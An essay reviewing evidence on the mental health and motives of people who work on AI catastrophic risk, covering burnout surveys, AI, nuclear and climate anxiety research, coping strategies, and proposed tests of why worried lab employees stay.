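### A survey of people who work on catastrophic risks

The best available survey comes from Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking. He described it in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems. His team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and between 60 and 110 answered each question.

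Very few of them seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. But 52 percent said that psychological difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. The median respondent picked six difficulties from a list, which included these:

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
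| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

People who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about struggling, while those who burned out completely have probably left the field. The first effect would raise the survey's figures and the second would lower them, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Even with a random sample of 80 people, the 68 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

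Most of the common difficulties on the list occur in any demanding job. In 2020 the journal *Nature* surveyed more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, most of whom work on short contracts. About half had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, and presumably few of them were worried about human extinction. Fear of death, the difficulty most obviously connected with a catastrophe, is the least common in the table.

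Still, the danger may make ordinary pressures harder to escape. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a summer at Constellation, a workspace that many AI safety organisations share. One resident arrived fairly sure of wanting a career in the field, burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. People there also discuss AI over lunch, go home to housemates who work on it and meet the same people at evening events.

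A senior programme manager suggested to the essay's author that people in AI safety can burn out without working especially long hours, because it's hard to justify a rest when the work might help save humanity. One of Greenberg's respondents similarly wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". The idea is plausible, but the essay's author accepts that Constellation is an unusually intense place and that other high-pressure fields may produce similar patterns.

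### Studies of AI anxiety in the public

Theara Coleman's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026) reports that more people are bringing worries about AI to therapy. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. Thriveworks sells therapy, so it benefits from a high figure, and that figure may include people who worry about their jobs but not about extinction. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that most people in its American sample disagreed with gloomy, p(doom)-style views.

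*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reported that 96 percent of 300 people in Saudi Arabia had a fear of death linked to advances in AI, and 93 percent were anxious about meaninglessness. But the researchers recruited people through social media, and nearly half of them had not heard of tools like ChatGPT.

The questions were also a problem. Alkhalifah and colleagues added a phrase about recent AI development to the start of every statement in a general questionnaire about death, fate, guilt and similar worries. Anyone who often worries about death could agree without having AI in mind, and no comparison group answered the original statements.

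The totals seem to count people as anxious about a topic if they gave an anxious answer to any of its two or three questions. For instance, the study reports that 79 percent were anxious about emptiness, although neither question on that topic drew an anxious answer from more than 57 percent. Also, 82 percent answered "no" to "I know life has meaning", which suggests that many people misread the English-language questions.

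*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) used a much better sample of 3,270 adults, chosen to match the German population in age, sex and region. Only about 11 percent of those invited completed the survey, but most of its questions were about well-being, so it probably did not attract mainly people with strong views on AI. The average AI anxiety score was about 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little below the midpoint. People with more AI anxiety also tended to have more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of 0.34) and depression (0.32).

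The correlations are moderate, and AI may not have caused the symptoms, since anxious people tend to worry about many things. The questions cover learning to use AI, losing jobs, misuse and machines that get out of control, but none mentions extinction. So the study gives little idea of what it's like to believe that everyone might die.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review of how to diagnose and treat the condition, defines it broadly as fear and stress from not understanding or controlling AI well enough. The definition fits lab employees on control but not on understanding, since Marks says the most senior people at the labs worry most.

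### Nuclear fear in the 1980s

Psychologists have studied two older fears of catastrophe far more thoroughly than fear of AI. Jerald Bachman, who helped run a large national survey, reported that the share of American high-school seniors who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7 percent in the mid-1970s to about 31 percent in 1982. By then, about a third of seniors agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind in their lifetime.

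In 1987 the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research and found that typical Americans thought nuclear war fairly unlikely but did not expect to survive one. They seldom worried about it, and they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons but did nothing to bring one about. By that standard, an employee of an AI company who fears AI and goes to work as usual is behaving normally, although the employee is helping to build the technology they fear and most Americans in the 1980s had no part in building nuclear weapons.

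In June 1982 around a million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared activists with other Americans in 1983 and found that activists were more likely to believe that citizens could prevent a war and to feel a moral responsibility to try. This fits later research on fear and efficacy. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a similar, newer study in which people's beliefs about how the world will end predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore threats such as AI and climate change.

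It is less clear whether the fear did lasting harm. A Finnish team led by Kari Poikolainen asked teenagers around 1990 how often they feared nuclear war, then examined many of them five years later. Those who had feared it at least once a week had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder, such as depression or an anxiety disorder. This is one of the few studies to follow people over time, so it is better evidence than a single survey. But teenagers who were already vulnerable may have been more prone to fear a war, in which case the fear was an early sign of their problems rather than the cause.

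Worry about nuclear war also fell in the late 1980s as US-Soviet relations improved, although both countries still had thousands of warheads. So this kind of dread doesn't have to build up year after year. It seems to depend heavily on the news, which would help explain why so many AI employees spoke of fear in the months after the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

### Climate anxiety and what people do about it

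In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. They found that 59 percent were very or extremely worried about climate change and 56 percent agreed that humanity was doomed. More than 45 percent said their feelings about the climate negatively affected their daily lives.

That last figure counts anyone who said their feelings harmed at least one thing from a list that included eating, sleeping, studying and relationships. A few bad nights would be enough, so the figure doesn't imply mass illness. The share ranged from about a quarter in the United States to about three-quarters in India and the Philippines. Many young people in the Philippines have lived through severe typhoons, so they may have been describing the effects of disasters as well as dread of the future.

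Researchers who ask specifically about impairment usually find less of it. Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues reported in 2022 that most people they surveyed in Britain worried about climate change, but only about 5 percent had notable climate anxiety, which they measured by symptoms such as trouble sleeping or concentrating. They surveyed adults of all ages and Hickman surveyed only young people, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But worry is much more common than impairment, as it was among Greenberg's respondents.

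Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) asked whether anxious people at least do more about the problem. They surveyed 12,246 people, most of them students, in 32 countries:

| What went with more climate anxiety | Countries with a significant link |
|---|---|
| Worse mental well-being | 31 of 32 |
| More environmentally friendly behaviour, such as saving energy | 24 of 32 |
| More environmental activism, such as joining protests | 12 of 32 |

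Anxiety was associated with lower well-being in almost every country, but with activism in only 12, mostly wealthy democracies, where protesting may be easier or safer. This suggests that anxiety leads to political action only when people also have an opportunity to act.

Anger may be more useful than anxiety. In a survey of more than 5,000 Australians, Samantha Stanley and colleagues (2021) found that people who felt angrier about climate change took more action and had better mental health, once the researchers took their anxiety and sadness into account.

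Acting with others may also protect anxious people from depression. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) studied 284 American students and found that climate anxiety was linked to symptoms of depression mainly among those who took little part in collective action. Individual steps, such as recycling, didn't weaken the link. But students who were already depressed may not have had the energy to join a group, so the study can't show that joining one would have helped them.

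All these studies compare different people at a single point in time, and none of the participants thought their job was making the problem worse. An oil engineer with climate anxiety would be a closer parallel to a worried AI developer, but few researchers have studied such people.

### Ojala's three kinds of coping

People who are equally worried can deal with it in very different ways. Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, studied how young people cope with climate change by giving questionnaires to 293 children of about 12 and, in a later study, to 321 teenagers. She distinguished three kinds of coping:

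| Kind of coping | What young people do | A similar response to AI | Link with environmental action | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the problem (problem-focused) | Look for information and plan what they can do themselves | An engineer moves to a safety team | More action | More negative feelings in everyday life |
| Distancing from the emotion (de-emphasising the threat) | Decide that people exaggerate the problem or that it won't affect them | An engineer decides that superintelligence is decades away | Less action | No consistent benefit |
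| Finding meaning (meaning-focused) | Remind themselves that more people now take the problem seriously and that others are working on it | A researcher takes heart from the 1,300 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* | More action | Higher life satisfaction and more optimism |

The children who did the most to cope with climate change through action felt worse than those who did less. One child can't stop climate change, so thinking constantly about what to do may keep the problem in mind without solving it. It's also possible that the unhappiest children felt the most need to act. Children who both acted and found meaning had fewer negative feelings than those who only acted, so the two kinds of coping seem to work best together.

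Ojala took the idea of meaning-focused coping from the American psychologist Susan Folkman, who had studied people caring for partners with AIDS before there was an effective treatment. These carers could not save their partners and were often miserable, but they also reported good moments and feeling that their care was worthwhile.

Ivanov and Meindertsma belong to the same movement but feel very differently about the work. Ivanov says he finds working on AI safety fun and wouldn't swap it for another job. Meindertsma feels responsible but enjoys his ordinary programming work more, and he sometimes has to put the subject out of his mind to function. So an activist may need some distancing too, and a dark joke can serve the same purpose. Ojala's results concern people who rely on distancing and don't show that an occasional break is harmful.

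People can find meaning in the danger itself. On the podcast, host Luisa Rodriguez remembered feeling a kind of high when she first took existential risk seriously, and therapists told her this was common. Greenberg thought people are naturally drawn to the idea that they have special knowledge on which the fate of the world depends. This could keep someone in a difficult job for years, but it could also make them reluctant to consider that the danger may be small.

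For people who build AI, finding meaning also comes close to self-justification. Several of Ojala's statements express trust in others, for example that scientists will find a solution. A lab employee who similarly trusts the company's alignment team will probably feel better, whether or not the team deserves that trust. Among Swedish schoolchildren, this kind of hope was associated with saving energy. Nobody has tested whether it makes AI developers work harder on safety or just makes them more comfortable with their current work.

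### Advice with evidence behind it, and advice without

Therapists often teach anxious people to examine the evidence for a frightening thought. Greenberg thinks this doesn't help people who have already studied the evidence on AI and still believe the danger is real. A psychiatrist who assumes that AI anxiety comes from misunderstanding could easily recommend it to them anyway.

Research on cancer gives him some support. Former patients often fear that the disease will return, and no therapist can promise that it won't. Nina Tauber and colleagues (2019) pooled 23 controlled trials of psychological treatment for this fear and found a small average benefit (Hedges' *g* = 0.33). The effect was 0.24 for traditional cognitive behavioural therapy, which mainly challenges the content of thoughts, and 0.42 for newer forms, which teach people to respond differently to worry without first disproving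 it. Someone who fears AI may therefore benefit from therapy without changing their p(doom).

Thriveworks' therapists also recommend keeping a journal, which is free but will probably help only a little. In 2006, Joanne Frattaroli pooled 146 experiments in which people wrote about their thoughts and feelings or talked about them privately, and found an average benefit equivalent to a *d* of about 0.15.

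There is better evidence for teaching people to switch off from work, the most common difficulty in Greenberg's survey. In 2021 Tina Karabinski and colleagues pooled 30 studies of such training and found that it improved people's ability to detach from work in their free time by 0.36 standard deviations. But employers can do more than their staff can. When Maria Panagioti and colleagues pooled trials on burnout among doctors in 2017, changes to the workplace, such as shorter shifts, reduced burnout by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for programmes aimed at the doctors themselves. If the same is true of the AI Security Institute, more testers or longer deadlines would help its staff more than counselling would.

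Greenberg also advises people to check the news less. He subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, and suggests that people in AI choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He believes a stressful article usually reminds readers of a danger they already know about. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Alison Holman and colleagues surveyed 4,675 Americans and found that those who had followed the coverage for six or more hours a day reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the scene. Distressed people also seek out more news, so the coverage may have caused only part of the difference. Checking the news less is still sensible for anyone whose job doesn't depend on the latest announcement.

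The advice to take action has mixed support. In many countries, people who worry more also tend to act more, but the children Ojala studied felt worse when they acted without finding meaning, and the students Schwartz studied seemed to benefit only from acting with others. It is therefore reasonable to suggest that a frightened person join a group with a realistic aim, but less reasonable to promise that this will cure the fear.

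Other suggestions rest mainly on experience. Greenberg suggests that people who rely on guilt to motivate themselves experiment with other motives, such as curiosity or excitement about doing good. He borrows the idea from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, who calls such motives "clean fuel" because they don't do the psychological harm that guilt does. Greenberg admits that guilt often makes people productive, and he doesn't think they can simply switch to another motive. In another episode of 80,000 Hours, the therapist Hannah Boettcher discussed exposure therapy, in which people gradually face what they fear. The method works well for phobias, partly because patients learn that the disaster they expect doesn't happen. A person who fears extinction can't learn that from an exercise, though they may learn that they can bear to think about it.

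*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* argues for keeping up with family and old friends, who can offer support and notice when someone has changed. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) urges people trying to enter the field to get help early. The author had repeatedly mistaken signs of mental illness for a lack of discipline, and then put off writing the warning for about six months, partly because advanced AI seemed so close.

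## Observations that could tell the explanations apart

An employee who fears AI and keeps building it looks much the same to outsiders whether the reason is a careful calculation or a comfortable excuse. To tell the explanations apart, we need observations that would differ depending on which one is true. This table gives a prediction for each of the six explanations and for a simpler alternative, that people stay for money and status.

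| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned choice | Worried staff can say what would make them leave, and they leave when it happens | They stay after their own conditions are met |
| Self-justification | The same person worries less, or trusts the company more, as they invest more in the job | Their views follow the evidence, however much they have invested |
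| Avoidance | The people whom the idea frightens most turn down chances to learn about it | Frightened people look for more information |
| Powerlessness | Worried staff act once they have an action that could work | They still do nothing |
| Calm colleagues | People speak up or act once they learn how worried the others are | Learning this changes nothing |
| Mistaken dread | Most people who keep working privately think the risk is tiny | They give high estimates even when nobody can identify them |
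| Money and status | Worried staff leave once they have sold their shares | They leave when it costs them, or stay when they no longer need the money |

An observation can fit more than one explanation. An engineer who moves to a safety team as soon as a place opens up could be making a reasoned choice or trying to escape a feeling of powerlessness.

### Whether people believe what they say

Most of these explanations assume that worried developers mean what they say. A common objection is that if they did, they would act more drastically. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* reports that after Coxon resigned, some people thought his claim about his colleagues had to be false, because anyone who believed it would be "bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". In April 2026, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* raised a gentler version, asking whether we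 shouldn't expect people who face such a threat to "(non-violently) freak out" at some point.

Part of the reply is that someone can believe in a terrible danger and also believe that it is wrong to kill people. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thinks advanced AI will probably kill all humans and still rejects violence.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky makes a practical argument that attacking one company or researcher would not stop AI, because other companies would buy the chips and another researcher would make a different advance a few months later. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, in his view, but would only delay everyone's death slightly. Being certain of the danger therefore gives no one a reason to attack, just as a parent who is sure that their child has cancer has no reason to kill puppies,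 since that wouldn't cure it. Yudkowsky also points out that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 worked for treaties to stop the weapons from spreading, and did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were sincere.

This is a good answer to why frightened people don't turn to violence, but a weaker one for people who work at frontier labs, because they could legally resign, refuse to make models more capable or move to safety research. Yudkowsky accepts that other researchers would replace anyone who quit, but adds that this is true "whether or not you consider it an excuse".

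Goedecke suggests that for some developers, building AI is itself the drastic act. They think humanity can only survive in the long run with the help of a superintelligence, and that the first company to build one could stop all the others. Someone who believes this has a reason to work day and night. Goedecke also thinks that people who fear AI deserve to be treated as sincere, because they were writing about the danger two decades ago, when it was pure science fiction. But he uses "AI researcher" for anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone. The people writing about the danger that early were mainly Yudkowsky and his first readers, and their record is little evidence that an engineer who joined a lab last year is sincere.

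Philosophers have studied when a failure to act shows that someone doesn't really believe a claim. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, compares beliefs to maps that people steer by. A real belief changes with the evidence and, when relevant, affects what a person does. He thinks some supporters of conspiracy theories began by playing with an idea and forgot they were pretending. He calls the result a "shmelief".

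Levy thinks shmeliefs are rarer than some other philosophers suppose, because inaction often has a simpler explanation. Some people give answers they know to be false. When researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger, 15 percent of Trump voters chose Trump's, although it was plainly smaller. Other people make up an opinion when asked and never think about it again. Others hold real beliefs that are too vague to act on.

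The Pizzagate conspiracy theory, which held that senior Democrats were abusing captive children, gave anyone who believed it a clear reason to rescue the children. The Conversation describes two believers who responded very differently. Edgar Maddison Welch drove to the Washington pizzeria where he thought the children were and threatened the staff with a gun. The other wrote an online review that endorsed the theory and complained about the pizza.

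A 10 percent chance of extinction doesn't imply such a clear course of action. It could lead one person to resign, another to join a safety team and a third to try to build AI before a less careful company does, depending on what else they believe. By Levy's standard, staying at a frontier lab doesn't show that someone is pretending.

People can also be somewhere between pretending and fully believing. Hugo Mercier and Sacha Altay argue in *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022) that people can hold a belief "reflectively", so that it has only a limited effect on what they think and do. They were writing about false beliefs such as rumours, but people can hold true beliefs in the same way. A machine-learning researcher who answers "5 percent" in a survey may well hold the belief like this, or may have made up the number on the spot. Hubinger's statement is harder to explain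 this way, because he wasn't answering a survey and his job is to reduce the danger.

Some sceptics look at people's finances instead and ask why anyone who expects doom has a pension. But a sincere believer's finances should look almost normal. Suppose an engineer sees a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead in ten years. If the engineer borrows money now and repays it all at the end, there is a 10 percent chance of never having to repay. That makes it worth paying a higher rate of interest, but only by about 1 percentage point a year:

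(1 / 0.9)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.011

Ordinary borrowers' rates often differ by more than that. Even someone who sees a 50 percent chance should accept only about 7 extra points.

A better test would offer people a legal action they already think would help. An outside researcher could survey lab employees anonymously about their p(doom) and the actions they think would lower it. Some months later, the company could offer everyone with suitable skills a transfer to safety work at the same pay and rank. If the people who gave high estimates and said safety work helps were no more likely to accept than their unworried colleagues, their stated fear would have little influence on what they do, even if they reported it sincerely.

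### Whether worry fades with time in the job

If people ease their consciences by playing down the danger, they should worry less the longer they work on AI and the more they have staked on it. But in his thread after Coxon resigned, Marks wrote that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees have usually worked on AI longer and own more of the company, so his observation counts against the simplest version of the self-justification explanation.

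It is also one person's impression. Marks leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, so the senior people he knows best probably include many who chose safety research because they were worried. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to researchers' answers, although its survey covered the whole field, not just frontier labs.

Even if Marks is right, senior employees may be more worried because of when they joined. Anthropic's first employees chose a small company whose founders were known for worrying about AI, while recent recruits joined one of the most valuable companies in the world. Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026).

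Suppose people who joined in 2021 put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent on arrival, and people who joined in 2025 put it at 10 percent. Suppose also that everyone justifies their work to themselves and lowers their estimate by 2 points a year. In 2026 the first group would be at 20 percent and the second at 8 percent. Marks would see that senior people were much more worried, even though each of them had become less worried since joining.

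Self-selected groups can easily differ by that much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar was about 50 percent, ten times the median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The two surveys used slightly different wording and took place more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

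Departures can have a similar effect. The California television station KEYT describes Coxon as relatively junior and Hubinger as more senior. If worried junior employees tend to resign, while worried senior ones stay because they have more influence, the remaining senior employees will be more worried on average than the remaining junior ones, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Senior employees may also know more, since they are more likely to see the strongest unreleased models and full test results, which gave people good reason to worry in 2026. If so, their concern is useful evidence about the danger, but it doesn't rule out self-justification. What they learn could raise their worry while their stake in the company lowers it, and Marks would see only the combined result.

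Self-justification doesn't have to reduce worry, because people can instead become more convinced that their work helps. Marks wrote that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. We would expect him to write that whether he had reasoned his way to staying or justified it afterwards. A good survey would therefore ask people both how worried they are and how much safer they think their company makes the world.

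Anonymous surveys could settle this if they began when people received a job offer and continued after they left. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones would remove the effect of differences between early and late recruits. Surveying people who turned the job down or narrowly missed getting it would also show how views changed among similar people who never did the job.

Answers from people who have left AI companies would be especially useful if they left for a reason unrelated to fear, such as a partner's new job in another city. If the job had been suppressing their fear, that fear should rise within a few months of leaving, even though they no longer see anything new inside the company. People who resign out of fear are less informative because they were already worried, and they may exaggerate the danger to justify what they gave up.

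The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would make another useful comparison. They should see much of the same evidence as senior employees without owning shares in the company. If information explains why senior people worry, evaluators should become more worried as they learn the same things. If the same alarming test results raise employees' worry less than evaluators', the employees' stake in the company is a likely reason. Evaluators probably start out more worried than most people, so researchers would need to compare how much each group's worry changes.

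An independent body would have to run the surveys and keep respondents' names secret. A frontier lab has so few senior researchers that managers could recognise some of them from their answers, and employees at OpenAI have reason to be careful after the dismissals there in October.

### Whether people who dismiss the danger avoid the subject

The best data on this question come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10 percent replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and only 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

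Field asked people how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with statements about the danger from AI. One idea was scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of everyone else.

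We would expect to see this if people dismissed the danger because they avoided thinking about it. But people need a reason to avoid a subject, and Field did not ask whether this one frightened them. He suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research. People can be unfamiliar with an idea because nobody taught it to them, or because they think AI is just a tool and see no point in reading about how to control it.

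The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about safety and learn its vocabulary. Field found that the more concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, but this correlation doesn't show that they avoid the subject out of fear.

The gap is also based on very few people. About 23 percent of the sample, or roughly 26 people, counted as familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 percent of them who agreed were about four people. Safety researchers strongly disagreed that people can always turn AI off, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose eight of the 26 were safety researchers and none of them agreed. Then 4 of the other 18 agreed, or 22 percent. The difference between 22 and 41 percent could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

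Field also ran an experiment, which could have been more informative. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts to read and asked for their opinions before and afterwards. The texts were a piece by Stuart Russell, a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

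If people were sceptical only because they had never heard the arguments, we might expect reading them to reduce that scepticism. Field's survey could have missed such an effect, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the last part, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, the effect would have needed a *d* of about 0.85 for Field to have a good chance of detecting it. If more of the 24 people who dropped out had been given Aschenbrenner's frightening account than the magazine article, that would hint at avoidance, though it might only mean that they found the account long or silly.

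To separate fear from lack of interest, researchers could measure how upsetting AI experts find the thought of extinction, then let them choose what to read for twenty minutes. The choices would include a technical article on scalable oversight that never mentions disaster, a vivid account of how AI might kill everyone, and something unrelated to safety. Experts who find AI safety boring should skip both safety articles, while those who avoid the subject out of fear should skip the vivid account but be fairly willing to read the technical one. If the experts who dismissed the danger mostly skipped both, and were no more upset by the thought of extinction than their colleagues, avoidance would be a poor explanation for their scepticism.

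### Whether money and status are enough

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November 2026. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, employees held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares in other forms of pay. At the offer price, these were worth about $235 billion:

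1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Most have much less than the average. An estimate that Cameron cites puts up to 2,800 people above $10 million, so the median employee has perhaps $10 million. Estimates of the number of early employees with at least $100 million range from 400 to 600.

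Explaining why people stay in a job that pays this well doesn't require a theory from psychology. Marks himself puts "commercial incentives" first when he explains why developers continue despite the danger. For an employee who thinks the danger is small, money and interesting work are probably enough reason to stay.

Money explains less about the people who are most afraid. If money had been Coxon's main concern, he could have waited two months until his first Anthropic shares were his to keep, then published the same warning. But his OpenAI shares probably meant he could afford to leave. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares.

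Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. These cases show that fear can matter more than a great deal of money to some people, but we don't know how many equally frightened people stayed because of their shares.

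Some people have also turned down money to stay at Anthropic. In 2025 Meta was reportedly offering researchers at rival companies signing bonuses of $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei said that many of his employees refused such offers and that some wouldn't talk to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. At least seven people from OpenAI accepted. Amodei had an interest in describing his staff as loyal, and some of those who refused may have expected their Anthropic shares to be worth even more. Because both companies build advanced AI, choosing between them also doesn't show whether someone would give up the work altogether.

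Asking people about their motives won't settle which explanation is right. Axios reports that Anthropic asks job applicants about putting its mission ahead of its share price. One applicant was asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy and the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, so many will know what to say. The question therefore selects people who are good at sounding concerned about safety, though it may also select people who really are concerned.

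Status is even harder to test as a motive than money, because almost anything a developer does can earn somebody's admiration. Employees who stay have their colleagues' respect and a part in famous work, while Coxon became known around the world by leaving. Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave each of them with $4 billion out of about $20 billion, but large gifts bring status too. To test whether status keeps people at work, researchers would have to find out in advance whose approval each person cares about.

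The listing does make it possible to test whether pay keeps frightened employees at Anthropic. If it does, many should leave once they have sold enough shares, because extra money should matter less to people as they become rich. On the common assumption that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable, an extra $1 million is worth about 30 times as much to someone who has $1 million as to someone who has $44 million. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its results for 2026.

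Other employees will also leave, since people with $10 million can retire whether or not they fear AI. Researchers would therefore need anonymous estimates of p(doom) from before the main share sales, which an independent body could match with later departures. They would compare worried and unworried employees with similar jobs, wealth and amounts of stock still to vest. If both groups left at the same rate, money had probably not kept the worried employees there. If the worried employees left much faster, their shares had probably kept them there, whatever they said about making AI safer.
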